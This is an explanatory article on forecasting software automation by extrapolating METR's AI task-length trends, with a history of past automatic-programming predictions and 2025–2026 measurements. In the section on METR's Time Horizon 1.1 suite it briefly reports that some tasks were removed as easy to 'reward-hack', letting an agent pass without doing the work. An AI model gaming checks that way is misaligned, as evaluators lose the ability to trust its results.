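# Trend extrapolation in forecasts of software automation, and the difficulty of long software projects

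## What it means to extend a capability trend

Trend extrapolation forecasts by fitting a pattern to past measurements and extending it to dates or task sizes that nobody has measured yet. Forecasts of software automation, meaning AI that does software work without human help, rely heavily on it. The measurements are usually a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) or the length of programming task that the model can finish. The best-known series of task lengths comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The Indian Express, in *How do you measure an AI boom?*, compared METR's chart with Moore's law, the steady growth in the density of components on computer chips that held up for more than fifty years.

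People disagree about how far such a curve can be extended. Some extend it until AI does software work, and then AI research, on its own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that on a naive extrapolation full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, may be less than a year away, and that there are no clear bottlenecks. Others reply that a project ten times as long is more than ten times as hard, so steady progress on short tasks will not carry over to long ones. Ramez Naam raises a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He accepts that the curves may be right about benchmarks but argues that real work is far messier. He estimates that extrapolated charts overstate the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than thirty.

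### Straight lines and other shapes

"Linear extrapolation" usually means extending a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 to 16. The phrase causes confusion because a straight line on such an axis represents exponential growth, as *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes of METR's chart. A METR note of January 2026, for example, describes a trend that doubles every six or seven months and calls its continuation a "linear extrapolation".

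Four trend shapes come up often in this debate. Suppose the length of task AI can complete has just risen from 8 hours to 16 in seven months, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 167 hours, a working month.

| Shape | Rule | On a logarithmic axis | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds 8 hours every seven months | Bends over and flattens | About 11 years |
| Exponential | Doubles every seven months | Straight line | About 2 years |
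| Superexponential | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | Bends upward | About 19 months |
| Sigmoid | Grows fast, then levels off at a ceiling | Nearly straight, then flat | More than 2 years, or never if the ceiling is too low |

In the superexponential row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 63 months and the curve goes vertical at a definite date. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that an AI able to do every task that human experts can do, however long, would have no upper limit on its task length. If such a system ever arrives, the long-run trend will have been faster than exponential. This argument is sound, but it follows from the definition and gives no date. Forecasts of the date are very sensitive to how quickly the doublings shorten. According to the METR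 note of January 2026, this parameter alone can move the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050 in the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

Ordinary benchmark scores must eventually level off in a sigmoid, since no model can score above 100%. A task length in hours has no such ceiling, but it could still level off, and the early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, gives one reason for not fitting a sigmoid, which is that with only the left side of the curve, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The same page reports that an exponential fits the data for models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear curve or a hyperbolic one (a superexponential that reaches infinity at a fixed date).

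### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon. The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI runs. Agents, AI models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

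The procedure starts with a set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). A mid-sized one is to write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and a long one is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip (8 hours). METR (2026) later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or longer. Each task is meant to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

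Next, people do the tasks while being timed. METR's staff did the very short ones, and outside professionals with about five years' experience on average did most of the rest. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. Researchers estimated the time when nobody had succeeded under timed conditions, as with 21 of the original tasks. The people being timed were new to the work, which can add a lot of time. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. "Human time" is therefore closer to a newcomer's time than to an experienced colleague's.

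Then agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Partial progress below the pass mark counts as a fail.

Last comes the curve. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to task length:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, and the left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. α reflects the model's general ability, and β is the amount the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. The resulting curve is a sigmoid, but it describes one model across tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't show whether progress over the years will level off.

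At even odds, p/(1−p) is 1, so the left side is zero and log2(t) = α/β. That value of t is the 50% horizon. A model's chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of that length. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

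### Reading off the 80% horizon

Half the time is a low standard for most purposes, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. Success at four in five means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Putting that into the formula gives

80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.39/β)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average β on its original software tasks at roughly 0.6. Then 1.39/0.6 is about 2.3, so the 80% horizon sits 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, at about a fifth of its length. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of about 2. (METR also publishes a version of the formula that uses natural logarithms throughout. There the same slope is about 0.87, and anyone who plugs in 0.6 will get a tenth instead of a fifth.)

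The 80% horizon is on average about a fifth of the 50% horizon, but the ratio varies between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a factor of four. For Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, the figures in METR (2026), a note on the group's modelling choices, imply horizons of about 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes, a factor of ten. The gap is this wide partly because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The fit accommodates those failures with a shallower curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Comparing two forecasts therefore requires knowing which horizon each one extends.

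### One extrapolation, worked through

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues put at 212 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate. The doubling time was 104 days for 2024 models alone.

METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on its present tasks, so this extrapolation starts at 16 hours and ends at a working month of 167 hours. That is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings, which would take about 24 months at seven months per doubling and about 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling, near the faster pace of 2024. These figures are for the 50% horizon. Reaching 80% success on month-long tasks would take another 2.3 doublings if β stays at 0.6, adding 16 months at the slower pace and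 8 at the faster.

Errors in the starting level matter much less than errors in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues show this with o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, a month-long horizon is about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be only 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

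The kind of error a sceptic alleges therefore matters. Naam grants that under exponential growth even a hundredfold gap between benchmarks and real work is only about seven doublings, or roughly four years at the slower pace and two at the faster. If benchmarks overstate AI's ability by a fixed factor, the predicted capabilities arrive later but the growth rate is unchanged. An error in the pace would undermine the forecast more, and both sceptical arguments allege one. Naam says that the gap is widening month by month. Those who hold that difficulty grows faster than length expect each doubling of the horizon to be harder than the last, in which case the doubling time would grow and the trend would fall below the straight line.

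### A score, a task and a job

Forecasts also treat as one three claims that need separate evidence: that a score will rise, that people can hand a task over to AI, and that AI will do a whole job or project. Zvi cites an accelerating capability index and evidence that AI is already speeding up research, and concludes that AI research as a whole will be automated. Naam's reply is mostly about which tasks people can hand over today, so both can be right about their evidence and still disagree completely about the conclusion.

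The straight line on METR's chart is direct evidence only that scores are rising. Even the highest-scoring models can be less useful than their scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

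Delegating a task requires reliability and a way to notice failure. According to the January 2026 METR note, a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than that. Some work is only worth automating at 98% success or better. For the model with a 10-hour horizon in the example above, the fitted curve would put the 98% horizon at about seven minutes, but even that estimate deserves little trust because METR has far too few tasks to measure such high reliability. Doubling the horizon also does not double the degree of automation, according to the note. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more labour. If each one takes twice as long, the person saves no time.

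Extending the trend to whole jobs is a further step. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because its tasks are so unrealistic. That seems too harsh, since the benchmark has tracked large gains in what AI can do with well-specified problems. But METR concedes much of the point about jobs, warning on its tracker page that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people, goals that no program can score, and knowledge that a newcomer lacks.

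Kwa and colleagues suggest a way to relate tasks to jobs. They reason that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with a month-long horizon might pick up the context of a workplace as a new hire does. But the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, and none of them tests this. It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean in practice. In its note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who still gets feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. It concludes that the suite cannot settle the question because no task in it involves repeated exchanges with a person.

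Records from a real workplace show that agents succeed at some parts of a job far more often than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate also differed by kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A researcher whose job includes both can hand over most of the monitoring but little of the coding.

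## Forecasts of automatic programming before large language models

People have predicted the end of programming for almost as long as companies have sold computers. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a blog post by a computer science teacher who uses a coding agent every day, dates the earliest such prediction to 1959 and counts a new one every ten or fifteen years since. Lists like this one tend to mix up two errors. Forecasters seem to have overrated technical progress when the promised tool never arrived or came decades late. In other cases the tool arrived and worked but demand for programmers grew anyway, which suggests that forecasters misjudged how cheaper programming would affect demand.

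### FORTRAN and the end of coding

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote in machine language or assembly language, spelling out each step for the computer. "Automatic programming" could mean any software that took over part of this work. John Backus, who led the IBM team that created FORTRAN, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that for many programmers it meant little more than writing short names in place of numeric codes and memory addresses. He writes that the systems before FORTRAN made programs easier to write but slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten. Some promoters claimed that these systems had almost human abilities to understand what a user needed, but closer inspection often showed them to be clumsy and full of exceptions.

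FORTRAN let scientists write calculations in something close to ordinary algebra, which a program called a compiler translated into machine instructions. The early benefit was shorter programs. In its preliminary specification, IBM (1954) reported that a hand-coded program usually had at least 5 times as many characters as the same problem in FORTRAN, and sometimes 20 times as many.

IBM based its forecast on a breakdown of costs. Of every dollar a customer spent solving an average problem, less than 25 cents paid for working out how to solve it, which the report called analysis and programming. More than 25 cents paid people to code and debug, about 25 cents paid for machine time during debugging, and about 25 cents paid for running the finished program. According to the report, FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Without the labor and machine time spent on them, solving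 the problem would cost less than half as much. The machine's output would also almost double, because debugging took up half of its usable time.

IBM's forecast was more careful than its reputation suggests. It did not predict that programmers would disappear or that analysis would become cheaper. Even if coding and debugging were free, a customer would still pay for analysis and for running the program, which together made up a little under half the original bill. Fred Brooks later argued that the lasting difficulty of software lies in the part of the work that such tools don't address. Some of the IBM team's expectations proved much more accurate than others.

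| What the FORTRAN team expected | What happened, according to Backus |
|---|---|
| A finished compiler about six months after the talks it gave customers in late 1954 and early 1955 | IBM released it in April 1957, more than two years later. Until then the team always thought it was about six months away |
| Compiled programs that ran about as fast as hand-written ones | The compiler's output startled programmers who studied it. No other compiler optimised loops as well until the middle or late 1960s |
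| Almost no coding or debugging | The first release checked poorly for errors, and its operating manual had 32 pages of error stops |
| A large effect on how people programmed the IBM 704 computer | In April 1958 over half of 26 computing centres surveyed were using FORTRAN for more than half of their problems |

Backus later called the team "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging, but the team was right about the speed of the compiled programs, the claim that customers doubted most. Years of slow systems had convinced programmers that nobody could automate efficient programming, and Backus thinks the customers at his talks had heard too many glowing descriptions of clumsy products to take him seriously. The customers dismissed a system that worked because they too were extrapolating, from a run of failures, though Backus admits that his team made the claim about speed more on faith than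 on knowledge.

Compilers largely replaced coding in the 1954 sense. By the autumn of 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 60 or so installations that had a 704. Yet the number of programmers kept growing for decades, and IBM's cost figures show how both could happen. Before FORTRAN, people accounted for roughly half of costs, with about half of that going to analysis and half to coding and debugging. If coding and debugging vanished, each problem would need about half as much human work, but total demand for that work would still rise if customers solved more than twice as many problems.

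IBM's report gave two reasons to expect more use: cheaper programming would make it more feasible to experiment with mathematical models, and it would open the 704 to a much wider range of people without expensive training. A similar change happened in the 1970s, when companies moved business software to languages of FORTRAN's generation. The consultant Roger Clarke notes that, according to commentators of the time, programmers wrote about as many lines a day in the new languages as in the old ones. Each line stood for more machine instructions, so productivity rose, while the job required less skill. The profession still grew, but computers were becoming far cheaper over the same decades, so better languages can explain only part of that growth.

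### Herbert Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made bolder claims after early progress had produced a handful of programs that could do things people associated with thought. In a 1957 talk quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts, Simon said that machines that could think, learn and create already existed, and that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

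Both forecasts were far too optimistic. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the talk. In 1980 machines could not do most human work, including most programming. Simon's later account of the field was much more modest. Creative Computing (1983) reported him saying that only in the previous five or ten years had computing power become cheap enough to make many AI methods cost-effective, rather than "intellectually interesting".

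Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how extreme the 1960 forecast was. In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work, meaning that even if machines could do everything, it would make economic sense to leave people the tasks at which machines were least superior. He listed work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving that no one had reduced to a procedure, and face-to-face services. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) judged that the predictions in Simon's 1960 essay about the economy of 1985 "hold up remarkably well".

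Simon's economic forecast held up better than his timetable, but it has faced only an easy test. People kept the flexible work partly because machines could not do it, so it is still unknown whether comparative advantage alone would keep people employed if machines could do everything. Reading his technical claim in context does not weaken it. Simon did say that machines would be *capable* of any human work within twenty years, and they were not.

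The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in a passage that the blogger Willison reproduces, quotes Simon as also saying that programmers had a much better chance of dying out as a profession than of gaining unlimited power, and that computers would do more and more of their own programming. The quote gives no date for either outcome. Ng places it in the 1960s, when programmers were moving from punched cards to keyboards and terminals. He argues that this was a better time to learn programming because it was getting easier, and that people who now advise against learning to code are repeating Simon's mistake. Simon's prediction was certainly poor career advice for the following sixty years, but that does not settle whether the same advice is wrong today, because easier tools can draw people into programming only while programmers are still needed.

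### Programs without programmers

By the early 1980s, the promise of automatic programming had moved from scientific calculation to business software. James Martin's book *Application Development Without Programmers* promoted what he called fourth-generation languages. In these largely "nonprocedural" languages, the user described the result, such as a table of sales by region, and the system worked out the steps. This was useful for routine reports, which office workers could get without waiting for a programmer.

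The preface is vaguer than the title. In the passage Willison quotes in *Application development without programmers*, Martin wrote that application development had barely changed in twenty years and that the new languages "promise to change the entire fabric" of data-processing work. He expected a major change for staff, from the manager down to the junior programmer, and thought many would resist it. In that passage he gave no date and did not predict that programmers would disappear. The languages found lasting uses in databases, reports and websites. Programmers kept writing most other software in general-purpose languages such as Python, which absorbed some of the new languages' features. A generous judge could call the forecast correct, since millions of people now query data without thinking of themselves as programmers, but someone judging it by the title would call it wrong.

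Forecasts of "automatic programming" are just as hard to score, because the term's meaning kept changing. In 1954 it covered symbolic addresses, and later it covered FORTRAN. In 1988, three decades after compilers had taken over the work the term once described, Charles Rich and Richard Waters were still discussing its future in "Automatic Programming: Myths and Prospects". Automatic programming in the 1954 sense arrived within a few years, so anyone who says it "never came" is using a later meaning.

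Japan's Fifth Generation project is a clearer case of a tool that was never built. Japan announced the ten-year plan to build intelligent computers in 1981, when AI had just begun to make money. The successful products were expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. Muehlhauser cites R1, which configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But by the early 1990s the ten years had passed, and nobody had built a generally intelligent computer.

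How much this counts against forecasters depends on what they were forecasting. Muehlhauser concludes that most of the excitement of the early 1980s was about useful narrow systems, not human-level intelligence, and narrow systems were worth their cost for a while. Several insiders also saw the danger of inflated expectations. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott opened a conference panel by warning that they could end in an "AI winter". In 1982 *Fortune* described a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent one. Those who tried the next step usually ran into a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities to search grows much faster than the size of the problem. This was an early version of the concern that long software projects are harder than their length suggests.

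### A forecast that was slightly slow

Machine learning researchers gave a more cautious forecast in 2016. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked them how many years it would take before various tasks became feasible, including "write good Python code". The median answers for that task were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for a 50% chance and 20 years for a 90% chance, which puts the 50% date at 2026. Levermore (2023) reviewed 32 of the tasks and judged that AI could already do this one by February 2023.

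The miss is small. Linear interpolation between the researchers' 10% and 50% answers gives about a 30% chance that AI would write good Python by then, and things with a 30% chance happen often. The researchers did well across all 32 tasks. Levermore counted 10 milestones met, where the forecasts implied about 9. He also calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the forecasts. This score is the average squared gap between each stated probability and what happened, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers' score would have been worse if all their dates had been one and a half times as far in the future, or one and a half times as close.

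Progress was faster than expected in coding and text generation but slower in robotics and game playing, so the forecasts did not underestimate progress in general. Levermore warns that his judgements of which milestones had been met are somewhat subjective, and that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting. The Python milestone also covers only a single task, which is much less than a whole project or a programmer's job. But AI Impacts fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers, so these results are better evidence about forecasters than any of the famous quotations.

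### Driverless cars

Carmakers' forecasts of self-driving cars offer a comparison from outside software, and they gave firmer dates than most. In August 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service in 2021. It missed the date, and Argo AI, the self-driving company it had backed, closed in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but in 2020 it had none. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and later expanded to other American cities. A 2016 forecast that driverless taxis would exist within five years would have been correct, but in 2026 they still operate only in particular cities rather than anywhere a person can drive.

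### How far the old record can be trusted

*Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* is good evidence that the same sales pitch keeps returning, but it can't show how often predictions of new programming tools came true, because it includes only forecasts that failed. The prediction that FORTRAN would compile to efficient code was one of the more daring of its decade, and because it came true, hardly anyone remembers it as a prediction.

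The most quotable forecasts may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives reasons to doubt the whole article, whose errors include calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In 1967 Minsky had published a less absurd but still too optimistic forecast, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

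Confident people also leave more of a record than doubtful ones. Most early AI papers said nothing about how fast the field would progress, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to put their views in writing. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives some idea of wider opinion. Of those surveyed, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Simon's timetable was therefore a minority view even among people working in or near the field. But more than half of those surveyed expected human-level machines by 2022, which by most accounts was also too early.

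Large collections of forecasts are biased too. Muehlhauser examined one with 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's series of interviews. The people who assembled the collection had ties to the futurists, and he thinks searching other social networks might have produced a fairly different set.

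Many old forecasts are also impossible to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an article for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that he could learn little from them. The forecasts were often too imprecise to judge, and even precise ones can be hard to check against the facts. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and there is usually no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with. Among the software cases, Martin's preface and Simon's remark about programmers both lack a date, which leaves only four dated overshoots with clear outcomes: the FORTRAN schedule, Simon's two deadlines and the Fifth Generation. These are a reason to be wary of forecasts given in round numbers of years, but they are far too few to show how often such forecasts fail.

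The older forecasts also used different methods from today's. IBM reasoned from a breakdown of costs, Simon from the programs of his day and an argument about where they led, and Martin from a new class of products. None of them had repeated measurements of how much programming a machine could do, so their errors give little evidence about whether a line fitted to such measurements will hold. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that fitting lines led to the opposite error. He wrote in 1963 that people extrapolate along a straight line while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so prophecies are "more often than not" far too conservative.

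A few forecasters did have a measured trend to extrapolate. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. In all three, they extended the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the human brain's. They had good data on that growth, but to predict when human-level AI would arrive, they had to assume that enough computing power would produce it.

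## What the task-length and benchmark series show

Forecasters today can extrapolate AI's results, such as the length of the tasks it completes or its test scores, as well as computing power, which was all Moravec and Waltz could use. The main series all show that progress in programming and mathematics sped up around 2024. These series are hard to continue because models tend to reach the top of a scale within a year or two of its release.

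### METR's first two sets of tasks

METR chose to measure task length because agents seemed to have most of the skills needed for single steps but struggled to carry out many steps in sequence. The time a task took humans did strongly predict whether agents succeeded. Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the models of that time completed almost all of the shortest tasks and succeeded less often as tasks got longer.

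"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" found that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019, and much faster in 2024 alone. Forecasters could extrapolate from either rate, but the seven-month one looked safer because it was based on six years of data, while the faster one was based on only a handful of models.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The removed and revised tasks generally had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or were easy to "reward-hack", meaning that an agent could pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Five of them appear below, along with two later models.

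| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
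| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long for the suite to measure reliably |

The values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Neighbouring intervals overlap too much for the table to show which of two successive models is better. In METR's January 2026 note on limitations, one of the paper's main authors makes the same point, admitting to having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, since models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but according to the note it still makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.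 From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, however, the horizon grew about ninetyfold, far more than the error bars could explain.

Changing the tasks also made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from METR's choice of tasks. The new suite steepened the trend line by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Most of the speed-up had still appeared on the old suite, which put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days.

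(METR's figure for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. It had not re-run the models from before 2023, and it joined their old values to the new series.)

### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little data to limit the estimate from above, and its interval extends to 66 hours. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier, and many people took this as a sign of sudden acceleration. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that the acceleration over those few months could be either real or a statistical artefact.

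Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, reached the upper end of METR's scale. The newsletter Faster, Please! described its result as roughly 16 hours in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR added the model to its chart on 8 May 2026, along with a warning about measurements above 16 hours, so the result is best read as a lower bound. If the true value was much higher, a forecaster who enters it as exactly 16 hours will fit too shallow a trend line.

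The 80% horizon has moved less evenly. For Opus 4.5, METR first reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, then a record, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, noted that the 80% figure was about the same as for older models. A few months later, by Naam's reading of METR's chart, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 4 hours. METR's curve fitting may explain some of this unevenness, because better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. A forecast made in late 2025 from the 80% series would have started from an unusually low point.

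### The November 2026 update

METR extended the scale on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research and development. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

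The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

That pace is slightly slower than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) METR calculated in January. The difference does not establish a slowdown, because METR changed the tasks between the two estimates, and a change of tasks alone had moved the earlier figure by 20 days. The "working week" is also approximate, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite and relied on estimates for the rest. Paying several skilled people to spend a week each on the same problem is expensive,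 and estimates of how long such a task takes can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Models did much worse on tasks that called for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Both tasks are relevant to whether AI can take over AI research, because deciding what to measure and telling good arguments from bad ones are large parts of a researcher's job. But a count of useful designs is a poor measure of how close the models came, because a design that needed one more revision and a worthless one would both count as failures. Results on two kinds of task also don't establish a trend. If METR gives the same tasks to later models, the scores will show whether judgment is improving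 more slowly than coding or started lower and is improving just as fast.

One explanation for the gap is how models are trained. Developers improve them with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easiest when a program can check each attempt, as in coding and mathematics, and harder when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

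### How far the 2025 line fell short

A forecaster in February 2025 could have extended either slope in METR's paper from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon. The table compares both extrapolations with the later measurements.

| Date | Doubling every 212 days (pace since 2019) | Doubling every 104 days (pace of 2024) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 3 hours | About 10 hours | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
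| September 2026 | About 6 hours | About 41 hours | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |

The older slope was clearly too shallow. Its prediction for February 2026 was below Opus 4.6's confidence interval, and its prediction for September was too low by a factor of about six. The 2024 slope came very close to the measurements, though this was partly luck, because the intervals are wide and the tasks changed before the last measurement.

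According to METR's note on limitations, a straight-line extension of the long-run trend would reach a working month (167 hours) in 2030. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, a working month is about two doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, leading models would reach it in spring 2027.

Even people who work on these measurements underestimated the pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee discusses forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. A month later, the software forecasts seemed "much too conservative". *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's figures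 did not show this slowdown as of November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year.

Errors in the human completion times could exaggerate the apparent acceleration of 2025. Random errors have little effect because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. For the same reason, the slope would barely change if the horizon of GPT-2, a 2019 model, were three seconds instead of half a second. A systematic error in the times for long tasks would matter more, because those tasks set the horizons of recent models. METR's note credits this concern to Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author.

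From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about 6.5 times in 986 days, or once every 151 days. If METR's estimates for long tasks are twice what they should be, and Opus 4.5's true horizon is therefore half the reported value, there was one fewer doubling and the doubling time rises to about 179 days. That is still shorter than the 212 days in the original paper, but about half of the acceleration would be gone.

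ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the human completion times more systematically. METR treats the average time of successful attempts as exact. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in that average, for failed attempts and for tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

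The reanalysis could not test one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, they would have finished those tasks sooner than the people who did the easy ones could have, and the long tasks would look shorter than they are. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true growth even faster. Witkin complains that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers. That is a fair objection to the horizons as absolute numbers, but it would affect the slope only if the bias differed between short and long tasks.

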